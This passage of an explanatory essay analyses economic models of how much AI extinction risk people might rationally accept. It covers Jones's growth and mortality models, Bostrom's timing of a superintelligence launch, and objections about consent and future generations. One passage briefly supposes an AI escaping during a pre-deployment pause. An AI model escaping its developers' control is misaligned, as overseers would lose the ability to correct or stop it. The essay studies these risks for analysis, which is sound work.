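All the results so far assume that a successful AI leaves death rates unchanged. Jones doubts this, because an AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. When he assumes that AI also halves the death rate, the extinction risk that a planner with γ at 2 would accept rises from 4.9% to 29%.

### Why the ceiling doesn't apply

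The ceiling limits how good each year of life can be, but not how many years a person can have. The planner adds up flow utility over time, so, apart from discounting, a person's hundredth year counts as much as her first.

Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", which is easiest to see in his first model. If each year brings a chance m of ordinary death and a chance δ of extinction, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters to her. If an AI adds half a percentage point to the annual risk of extinction and takes half a point off ordinary mortality, her chance of survival stays the same and she still gains from the economic growth.

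In the second model, people have a 1% chance of ordinary death each year, which gives them a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful AI cuts this chance to 0.5% and raises life expectancy to 200 years. The planner's effective discount rate of 2% includes the death rate, so it falls to 1.5%. A constant flow utility u, which was worth u/0.02, is now worth u/0.015. Even if AI did nothing for consumption, the highest acceptable risk would be

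δ* = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%

Flow utility cancels out, so this figure does not depend on γ or v. Jones's results with faster growth added are as follows.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, longer life alone justifies accepting a 25% risk of extinction. Faster growth adds only four percentage points to that, and infinite consumption adds little more than five. Longer life also makes the acceptable risk depend much less on risk aversion. With 10% growth alone, the acceptable risk is 18 times as high at γ = 1.01 as at γ = 3, but with halved mortality it is only about twice as high.

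Doubling the length of life might seem to justify a risk of 50%, and without discounting it would. Jones gives the example of a world in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives for a fixed time at a constant flow utility. A planner who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double their lifespans. Discounting lowers this to 25% because many of the extra years come late. (With discount rates close to zero, the acceptable risk in the second model can exceed 90%.)

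Some of the planner's gain comes from a larger population, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. If the birth rate is 1% a year, his figures imply that the planner discounts each person's future at 2% a year plus the death rate. Counting only people alive today, halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 3% to 2.5%, which justifies a risk of 17% rather than the planner's 25%.

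### How much longer?

Jones calls the doubling of life expectancy "a large change". It is much larger than halving death rates would produce in reality. His model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age, but an actual adult's risk roughly doubles every eight years. Halving it at every age would give a 40-year-old the risk of a 32-year-old and add about eight years to her life, rather than the hundred in his model. If she has 40 years left, eight more would justify an extinction risk of up to 17% without discounting, or 14% if she discounts at 1% a year.

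To add a century to people's lives, AI would have to stop ageing as well as cure the main diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes this.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom became known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and for arguing that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent so many future lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count, and asks when they should want superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans.

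He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could kill her immediately. Without it, she will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century if nothing changes. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks her life for no good reason.

His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. The launch raises life expectancy if

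(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any δ below 97%. This is the rule for the simple gamble again, with years of life in place of flow utility. Consumption doesn't appear in it, so neither does γ.

If AI added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also considers cases in which life after the launch is both longer and better. If each year were twice as good, the two limits would be 98.6% and 67%. More consumption could hardly make life twice as good. In Jones's calibration with γ at 2, even infinite consumption raises flow utility only from 6 to 7, and under log utility, consumption would have to rise 400-fold to double flow utility. Most of the improvement would have to come from something else, such as good health in old age.

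### When later years count for less

The 97% figure is based on weighting a year of life 1,400 years from now the same as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom uses as his medium case, the 40 years that people have left are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 undiscounted years. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%. Living forever would raise it only to 45%, because discounting limits the value of a longer life, much as bounded utility limits the value of consumption.

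People may also value additional years less when they already expect many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, doubling the length multiplies the value by only 1.41, and the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − 1/1.41, or 29%, compared with 50% if value rose in proportion to length.

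Bostrom assumes that added years lose value more slowly than this. Health economists' estimates typically imply that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74. Doubling the length of life would then justify a 40% risk. The next table applies his method to the choice between launching now and never launching, assuming life gets no better than it is today. Only the undiscounted figures in the first column appear in his paper.

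| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Years count equally | Power of 0.74 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% | 35% | 25% |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| 60 years, 3% discounting | 15% | 11% | 8% |

Most of the fall from 97% comes from discounting and the number of years gained, but the diminishing value of years also matters. It affects Jones's result too. If his planner maximised the expected square root of lifetime utility, her highest acceptable risk with halved mortality and γ at 2 would fall from 29% to 16%. For faster growth alone, most of this effect disappeared once today's flow utility was set to match what people pay for safety. With halved mortality, the same correction raises the figure only to 18%, because the level of flow utility has little effect on how much a longer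 life is worth relative to a shorter one.

Nobody knows how quickly added years lose value over several centuries, because people have no experience of such long lives, just as they have none of a thousandfold rise in consumption. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. Longevity would then justify almost no risk, and young people would have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom replies that people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want another year, but much weaker evidence that a person's five-hundredth year would be worth as much to her as her fiftieth.

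### How long to wait

In his later models, Bostrom lets people postpone the launch while researchers make the AI safer. The risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, but 2.5% of the people waiting die each year. A person who dies during the wait misses out on a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded. So if the current risk is p, waiting another year lowers her chance of that long life by about 2.5% × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk by more than this.

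If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the gain from waiting longer equals the loss when the risk is about 19%. People should launch immediately if the risk starts below that level, and otherwise wait until it falls that far. The table shows how the best waiting time changes as Bostrom adds each assumption.

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
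|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Added years lose value | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The risk at launch is high even after these waits. With all the assumptions in the last row and a starting risk of 50% or more, it is about 21%. If safety research halved the risk each year, the launch would come sooner and at a risk of about 4%. If research removed only 1% of the risk each year, people who started at 50% would launch at 48%. The acceptable risk depends heavily on the speed of safety research. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year and does not claim to know the right one.

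He then lets that speed vary. Before anyone has built the system, researchers can study only weaker ones, so he expects moderate progress. Once it exists, they can test it and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, it falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, before progress slows further. The best pause between building the system and deploying it is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

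If people in this scenario could also speed up development, they would do best at either level of risk to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Safety work is more productive once the system exists, so they would skip the five slower years before it. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly to the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

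This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size and length he assumed, and on researchers being able to study the finished system safely. In his models, the AI can cause extinction only at the moment of launch, so it cannot escape during the pause. If it could, reaching the capability sooner would be more dangerous, and a long pause could be dangerous too.

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the timing, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, move the work to the military or to less careful countries, or become permanent. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to include future generations in the timing analysis but left this out because the paper was already long. He also softened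 the claim that people alive today will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, calling it "clear" in the PDF but "plausible" in the online version.

### Do the medical gains need the dangerous system?

In their main results, Jones and Bostrom both compare the dangerous AI with a world in which mortality stays as it is. But weaker and safer AI could provide some of the same medicine. Jones notes that people already use AI for protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images, none of which requires a system that could wipe out humanity.

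Suppose that mortality in Jones's second model falls to 0.5% whether or not the planner adopts the dangerous AI. Faster growth is then the only benefit of adopting it, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 29% to 4.3% when γ is 2, and from 26.5% to 1.6% when γ is 3. The higher figures therefore apply only if mortality would not fall this far without the dangerous AI, or would do so much later.

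Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much later launch if they came from elsewhere. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer AI would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. But he doubts that weaker AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

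The same delays could hold back medicine invented by a superintelligence, but in his models mortality drops on the day of the launch. If the treatments took 20 years to reach people, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 44% to 21% with 3% discounting, but only from 97% to 95% without discounting.

The treatments might also never come, even if the AI is safe. Jones's planner with γ at 2 accepts a 29% risk of extinction if she is certain that a successful AI will halve mortality. The risk she accepts falls to 19% if she thinks the chance of this is 50%, to 12% if it is 25%, and to 8% if it is 10%. Bostrom's first model is far less sensitive to such doubts. Even a 1% chance that a successful AI brings a life of 1,400 years would justify a 25% risk of extinction, because it adds almost 14 years to life expectancy. This is Pascal's mugging again, with years of life in place of consumption.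 With 3% discounting, that 1% chance would justify a risk of less than 1%.

### Whose interests, and whose decision?

People who agreed about the risks would still disagree about when to launch. At a 3% discount rate, someone who expects to live another 60 years would accept a 34% extinction risk in exchange for having the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, while someone with eight years left would accept 80%. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner.

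The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a patient choosing whether to have an operation, whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation can't replace that consent because it gives the average effect on people's lives, not what they want.

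Häggström also doubts that most people would accept anything like these risks. He guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, people are much more cautious than any of the calculations for a 1,400-year life imply, including the one that combines 3% discounting with the square root.

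His other main complaint is that the paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom states this openly, but Häggström calls the statement a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for moving fast and then, when challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Several readers who discussed the paper online similarly argued that even a calculation limited to existing people should include their concern for their descendants and for humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex moral view and its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now.

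One reader pointed out that Bostrom's first model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing a random 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrific, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery leaves people with very unequal lives even if their chances were equal. These are reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't justify giving no weight to the loss of all future generations.

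The same reader also tested how much the timing would change if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In Bostrom's basic timing model, where the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch time for people alive today is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. Giving up that 10% would let them wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

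## What is lost if humanity dies out, and how does that change the result?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from being born. A person-affecting view such as the one Bostrom adopts counts only the people who exist. Jones's planner also counts future generations, but this changes the highest acceptable risk, δ*, only a little. Those generations would never exist if AI killed humanity, but they would inherit the gains if it didn't, so counting them raises both the potential loss and the potential gain.

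In Jones's second model, future generations matter only through the effective discount rate. Counting them makes a planner more patient, which can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If births match deaths at 1% a year, the rate is 2% for a planner who counts the newborn and 3% for one who doesn't. With 10% growth and γ at 2, the first planner accepts a 4.9% risk and the second accepts 5.5%. Under log utility, the first accepts 36% and the second 29%.

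### Patience with and without a ceiling

The next table applies Jones's formulas to a range of effective discount rates. Mortality stays as it is, and consumption grows by 2% a year without AI.

| Effective discount rate | Log utility, 10% growth | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 2, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.55% | 60% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

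The fall from 7.1% to 3.1% is Jones's example. He also shows that δ* for a singularity goes to zero as the discount rate does. When γ is 2, flow utility today is 1 unit below its ceiling, and ordinary growth shrinks this gap by 2% a year. The gap adds up to 1/0.02, or 50 units of utility, over all future years. A year at the ceiling is worth 7 units, so an immediate singularity is worth about as much as seven extra years of human existence. A planner who weighted every year equally and expected humanity to last another 1,000 years would accept a 0.7% risk of extinction for it. If she expected humanity to last a million years, she would accept a risk of about 1 in 140,000.

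Under log utility, the advantage of growth with AI over ordinary growth increases every year. A more patient planner gives more weight to later years, when that advantage is largest. As her patience increases, the extinction risk she will accept for 10% growth approaches 80%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that a more patient population would accept more risk, but its table shows that patience can also have the opposite effect. With 30% growth and log utility, cutting the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk from 34% to 88%. With γ at 1.5, the same cut lowers the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, and with γ at 2 it falls to about a sixth of its starting value. At slower growth, the effect can change direction. If AI brings only 5% growth and γ is 1.5, for example, some extra patience raises the tolerated risk, because a very impatient planner cares little about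 gains that take decades to arrive, but further patience lowers it.

The log planner's willingness to accept a large risk depends on growth continuing forever. After 1,000 years of 10% growth, consumption would be about 10⁴³ times today's. If physical limits instead stopped consumption at a million times today's level, the economy would reach that limit in 138 years with AI and 691 years without it. Growth without AI would then eventually catch up, and reaching the limit early would be worth about 193 years of life at the limit. A log planner who weighted a million future years equally would therefore accept an extinction risk of only 0.02%. For a planner that patient, a limit on consumption has much the same effect as a limit on utility.

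The ceiling on utility might also rise. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's suggestion that infinite wealth would buy a better life now than 1,000 years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and electronics to spend it on. If inventors would raise the ceiling just as fast without AI, later years are worth more and a patient planner has more to lose from extinction. If AI speeds up invention, she also has more to gain from it, but that gain lasts only until ordinary research produces the same things.

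### When AI adds people

If the singularity also halves mortality, patience has the opposite effect. With γ at 2 and the lower discount rate, Jones's acceptable risk rises from 3.1% to 91%, and it is 91% even with γ at 3.

Population growth explains most of this. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a fall in mortality from 1% to 0.5% permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. After 139 years there are twice as many people as there would be without the AI, and after 1,000 years there are about 150 times as many. The effective discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes a constant flow of utility worth eleven times as much. About 60% of that value comes from more than 1,000 years away.

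Jones checks whether permanently faster population growth is responsible by using his example of a world with a constant number of births, where doubling the length of life doubles the population only once. The planner there accepts a risk of up to 50%, and Jones concludes that the growth assumption is not important. The example does show that a patient planner can accept a very large risk without permanently faster population growth, but 50% is far below 91%, and the number of births could also fall.

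| What happens to births when people live twice as long | Population compared with no AI | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The birth rate stays the same | Grows faster for ever | 91% |
| The number of births stays the same (no discounting) | Doubles | 50% |
| Births fall in line with deaths | The same | 3.1% |

In the last row, longer lives add nothing to the planner's total. She adds up flow utility regardless of whose it is, so one life of 200 years counts the same as two successive lives of 100 years. Bostrom's person-affecting view treats those cases very differently, because the 200-year life belongs to someone who already exists. A planner who cares only about the average utility of the people alive each year would not value the extra population either.

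Part of the problem is that a single discount rate represents both how people value their own later years and how the planner values later generations. Houlden summarises a revised version of Jones's model that separates the two. If people discount their own future at 1% a year and AI doubles their life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, Houlden gives an acceptable risk of 25%, the same as for longer life alone at Jones's original discount rate. As long as the number of births doesn't change, every generation gains by the same proportion, so the weight on later generations cancels out and the planner can care about all generations equally without accepting a risk near 91%.

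Houlden also adds population growth to Jones's first model, in which the planner decides how long to run the AI. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI runs, she should stop when

v(c*) = g/(δ − n)

Population growth directly offsets the risk of extinction. With 10% growth, a 1% annual risk and population growth of 0.5%, the AI should run until a year of life is worth 20 times a year's consumption, compared with 10 times if the population is constant. With γ at 2, reaching that point takes 11 years instead of four and a half, and the total risk rises from 4% to 10%. Under log utility it takes 140 years, and the total risk is 75%. If the population growth rate, n, is at least as large as the annual extinction risk, δ, there is never a reason to stop.

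### Individuals die anyway, but humanity might not

Even a planner who values all generations equally has some reason to discount future welfare, because humanity might die out from a cause other than AI before later generations are born. An annual extinction risk of 0.1% from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers has the same effect as an annual discount rate of 0.1%.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare how extinction risk and ordinary mortality affect how much people discount the future, depending on what they care about. A purely selfish person discounts for both, since either would end her life. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself discounts only for extinction if the population is constant, because births make up for individual deaths. The discount rate based on the evolutionary survival of genes falls in between, since a death removes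 a whole copy of a person's genes but a birth passes on only about half. The table assumes that ordinary mortality is 1% a year, other extinction risks are 0.1%, and there is no other reason to discount. Its acceptable risks come from Jones's formula for a singularity with γ at 2.

| Whose interests count | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish individual | 1.1% | 5.1% |
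| A genetic lineage, with each birth counting half | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| A whole dynasty, or humanity | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude, paradoxically, that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk itself, which is a large exception because that is the purpose of safety research. The paradox is stronger when humanity also faces a separate danger. If nuclear war were likely to end humanity within a century anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe would save a shorter future.

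The difference between selfish and impartial interests also affects how long to wait. Suppose the only aim is to survive until a safe superintelligence exists, after which all other dangers end. If each year of waiting brings a chance λ of dying from something else, and safety research lowers the launch risk x at a rate a, the reasoning behind Bostrom's basic timing model gives a best launch risk of

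x = λ/(λ + a)

If research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch AI when the risk is down to about 1%. A government that fears a 1% annual chance of its own destruction should launch at 9%. An individual with a 2.5% annual chance of dying should launch at 20%, which is close to Bostrom's result. These thresholds differ even if all three decision-makers have the same γ and the same beliefs about AI.

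Better safety techniques could therefore raise the total risk by leading a government to launch sooner. Suppose the launch risk is 15% and a government is waiting for it to fall to 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until it is 1%. If a published technique cuts the risk to 8%, the government launches immediately. Without the technique, it would have launched five years later at the higher risk of 9%. The technique raises the total risk only if someone would have used those five years to stop the launch or make it much safer.

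The model has no economic growth and assumes that the risk from other dangers, λ, stays constant. Humanity is then certain to die out eventually, so it should launch at some point however dangerous the AI remains. If people could reduce those other dangers without superintelligence, they would have less reason to launch.

Houlden brings growth back in by letting Jones's planner pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual extinction risk. A six-month pause that lowered the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9% raised welfare only when γ was low and either the planner was patient or the risk fell to 0.9%. The gain was up to 3.3% of the value of the future, while in other cases the loss was around 0.4%. In another version, the planner chose the length of the pause, and each year of pausing cut the annual risk by 10%. The best pauses included one of five years, which cut the risk to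 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%. Lower discount rates made the best pauses considerably longer.

Houlden's original table showed no benefit from pausing when utility was more curved, but in August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had made it miss the best solution in some cases. His corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that are missing from the table. This is expected because, with γ at 2, the value of faster growth falls by only about 2% for each year of ordinary growth, while each year of waiting in this example removes 10% of the danger.

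### Is extinction worse than everyone's separate deaths?

Jones's planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, even when future generations are counted. Births are proportional to the number of people alive, so the death of 10% of them leaves every later generation 10% smaller.

If a catastrophe left survivors, they could rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years. He expected most people to take the opposite view.

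Jones's planner would agree with Parfit that the last 1% of deaths matter more than the first 99% only if her discount rate is low enough. Suppose a war kills 99% of 8 billion people, and the 80 million survivors live as well as before and increase by 1% a year until they reach the original number after 460 years. At a discount rate of 2%, the war destroys 98% of the value of the future, and killing the survivors would destroy only the remaining 2%. At 0.1%, the war destroys 30%, and killing the survivors would destroy the other 70%. In this example, the planner agrees with Parfit once her discount rate is below about 0.2%.

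This explains why extinction could be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, but it gives no reason to lower δ* again, because Jones's calculation already includes the future that extinction would destroy. Lowering it further would require a loss beyond the lives of present and future people. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the loss of human history and heritage might count, although they wonder whether these have any value apart from what living people get from them.

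Robson and Samuelson give an evolutionary argument for extra caution about shared risks. Suppose each member of a lineage has an even chance of having one surviving child or three. If the chances are independent, a large lineage doubles every generation, so it grows by a factor of 4 over two generations. If everyone has one child in bad generations and three in good ones, the lineage grows by a factor of only 3 over one bad and one good generation. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but the shared risk slows growth. If bad generations left no children, the first one would end the lineage.

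This logic makes a poor rule for a planner, though. Any repeated risk of extinction, however small, is fatal over enough generations, so a planner who cared only about the survival of the lineage would reject any economic gain that raised the risk.

A planner can give extinction a definite extra weight instead. Let L be a loss that occurs only if humanity dies out, on top of the loss of everyone's lives. If U is total discounted utility without AI and U_AI is the total with it, the highest acceptable risk becomes

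δ* = (U_AI − U)/(U_AI + L)

The next table uses Jones's second model with his original 2% discount rate. "Twice as bad" means that extinction causes an extra loss equal to the whole value of the future without AI.

| How bad extinction is compared with the loss of the lives alone | Log utility, 10% growth | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 2, 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |
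| Twice as bad | 22% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 10 times as bad | 5.4% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

A large enough L makes any of these planners cautious, including the one with log utility and the one who expects much longer lives. But we can't infer L from what people pay for their own safety, because an ordinary death doesn't cause the extra loss. Public spending is no better a guide, for the same reasons that Chevalier's estimate from asteroid defence is hard to interpret. Taken at face value, her figure would make extinction only a tenth as bad as the loss of the lives, and would raise the acceptable risk with γ at 2 from 4.9% to 34%.

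### A limit on the value of the whole future

The ceiling in Jones's models doesn't apply to total welfare, so his planner is reckless about population. Houlden mentions a well-known example, a gamble with an even chance of either extinction or slightly more than double the total welfare. The gamble is worth taking in expectation each time it is offered, but after ten rounds humanity has less than one chance in 1,000 of still existing.

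The same problem appears in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a version of the AI gamble by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024). An AI that could halve mortality and make consumption infinite could surely change the birth rate too, so harsimony replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth. If AI raises that rate from 1% to 2%, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 52%. As population growth approaches her discount rate, the acceptable risk approaches 100%.

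harsimony then makes additional people count for less as the population rises, just as additional consumption does. Using the logarithm of population reduces the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more sharply curved function reduces it to 8%. For the logarithmic version, harsimony sets today's population at 1 to simplify the formula. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, a world that stayed at today's population would be worth no more than extinction. The simplified formula in the post also implies a risk above 50%, so the 36% must come from different settings.

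As with consumption, the answer depends on where the scale starts. Suppose AI doubled the population from 8 billion and changed nothing else. A planner who valued people in proportion to their number would accept a 50% risk of extinction. A planner who used a logarithmic scale would accept 3% if the scale started at one person and 25% if it started at a billion. harsimony's 8% result is roughly the risk that infinite consumption alone would justify, because the more curved function gives almost no value to additional people at today's population.

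A more general approach is to limit the total value of the future, whether that value comes from more people, longer lives or better ones. Let X be total welfare, and let its value be X/(X + K), which rises towards 1 without reaching it, at a rate set by the constant K. The acceptable risk then depends on how close humanity would come to the limit without AI.

| Share of the limit reached without AI | AI doubles total welfare | AI multiplies it by 11 |
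|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 91% |
| 9% | 45% | 83% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 91% | 4.5% | 8.3% |

Jones's 91% rests on roughly the same elevenfold gain. A limit on total value can therefore overturn that result, although the ceiling on each person's utility can't. But it does so only if, even without the AI, humanity would achieve most of what is worth achieving. A planner who thinks today's civilisation is a tiny beginning would accept nearly as much risk as one who recognised no limit.

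One argument for such a limit is that it prevents very unlikely but enormous futures from dominating every decision. If the future could contain 10³⁰ happy lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would outweigh saving everyone alive today. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes a way to avoid this conclusion without limiting value. If existential risk is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough to have a vast future, so reducing the risk is important but not overwhelmingly so. In Thorstad's analysis, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. His argument depends on humanity being unlikely to last, whereas a limit on total value would apply even if humanity were sure to survive for a billion years.

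The main objection to a limit on value is that it makes the right choice depend on irrelevant facts. Beckstead and Thomas made this point with distant galaxies, but past welfare raises the same problem for the AI gamble. Suppose the future without AI would reach 91% of the limit, and the planner accepts a 4.5% risk of extinction for a chance to double its total welfare. If she also counts past welfare, and the past contained nine-tenths as much of it as that future would, the same formula gives 25%. The acceptable risk from AI would then depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt. An exponential curve, with value equal to 1 − e^(−X/K), avoids this because past welfare reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion, which leaves the acceptable risk unchanged.

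A limit on the total also fails to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a planner who adds up everyone's utility could prefer an immense population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller, happier one. A larger total still counts as better, however close it is to the limit, so she would keep that preference if both outcomes were certain, though she would accept less risk to bring about the immense population.

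## If richer societies become more cautious, should growth stop or speed up?

When γ is 1 or more, the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption, so people should become less willing to risk their lives for further growth as they get richer. In *Life and Growth* (drafted in 2010, published in 2016), Jones concluded that a rich enough society might stop growing. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner start from the same premise but conclude that humanity may be safer if it grows faster.

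### Choosing a speed limit

Jones compares growth to driving, since a society can go slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. In his simple model, people live for up to two periods. When young they consume c₀ and choose a growth rate, g, for the whole economy. If they survive to old age they consume c = c₀(1 + g), which is also what the next generation starts with. Faster growth kills more people. The chance of reaching old age is e^(−δg), where δ here measures how much danger comes with each unit of growth. Each generation maximises

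u(c₀) + e^(−δg) × u(c)

Suppose a generation considers growing slightly faster. For those who reach old age, this adds c₀ × u′(c) to utility, while the higher chance of dying first costs δ × u(c). At the best growth rate the two are equal, which gives

1 + g = [u′(c)c / u(c)] / δ

The term in brackets is the elasticity of utility, the percentage by which utility rises when consumption rises by 1%. It is the reciprocal of v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Growth therefore slows as v rises, and stops when v reaches 1/δ.

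If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the elasticity is always 1 − γ. In Jones's example, γ is 1/2 and δ is 1/10, so consumption rises fivefold in every generation and each person has a 67% chance of reaching old age. If the deaths are separate accidents, a third of each generation dies early and the economy continues. But if each generation instead survives or dies together, humanity has less than a 2% chance of lasting ten generations, and eventual extinction is certain.

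When γ is 1 or more, v rises without limit as people get richer, so it eventually reaches 1/δ. With v at 6 today and δ still 1/10, the first three generations choose growth of 27%, 12% and 5% if γ is 2, and consumption levels off at 1.57 times today's. Under log utility they choose 55%, 47% and 40%, and consumption levels off at 55 times today's. Consumption levels off at the same points in Jones's first AI model because the ratio of growth to danger is the same.

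A ceiling on utility makes growth stop much sooner, but growth also stops under log utility, which has no ceiling. Under log utility, a 1% rise in consumption always adds the same small amount to utility, while the life that people risk for it keeps getting better. Eventually the gain is too small to justify the risk. If γ is 1/2, the gain from a 1% rise grows in proportion to utility, so the gamble never becomes less attractive.

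### When scientists can save lives instead

In the simple model, people can become safer only by growing more slowly. In Jones's fuller model, scientists choose between inventing consumer goods and inventing things that save lives, such as drugs, seat belts and pollution scrubbers. Consumer goods don't kill anyone in this version, but making people safer takes scientists and workers away from producing other things.

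As people get richer, a growing share of scientists works on saving lives. In the long run, consumer technology improves at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the number of scientists working on it. Suppose the total number of scientists grows by 2% a year while the share in consumer research shrinks by 1.5% a year. The number in consumer research still grows by about 0.5% a year, so consumer technology improves at about a quarter of the rate it would if the share stayed constant.

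Jones says that concern for safety could slow growth in this model, for example from 4% to 1%, but would never end it. If consumption stopped growing, the value of life would stop rising relative to it, and life-saving research would leave fewer and fewer deaths to prevent. Moving more scientists out of consumer research would then no longer be worthwhile. Jones accepts that his simple model may be misleading on this point. A complete halt makes sense only if growth itself is dangerous and people have no other way to reduce the danger.

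### The danger of standing still

Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous even if nobody invented anything else. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war with weapons that already existed at between one in three and even. Jones's simple model leaves out such risks, so a society that stops growing in the model is perfectly safe from the dangers of technology.

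In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model the annual risk of catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, as depending on humanity's level of technology. If technology stayed at a level with a 0.1% annual risk, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years and almost no chance of avoiding it for 10,000.

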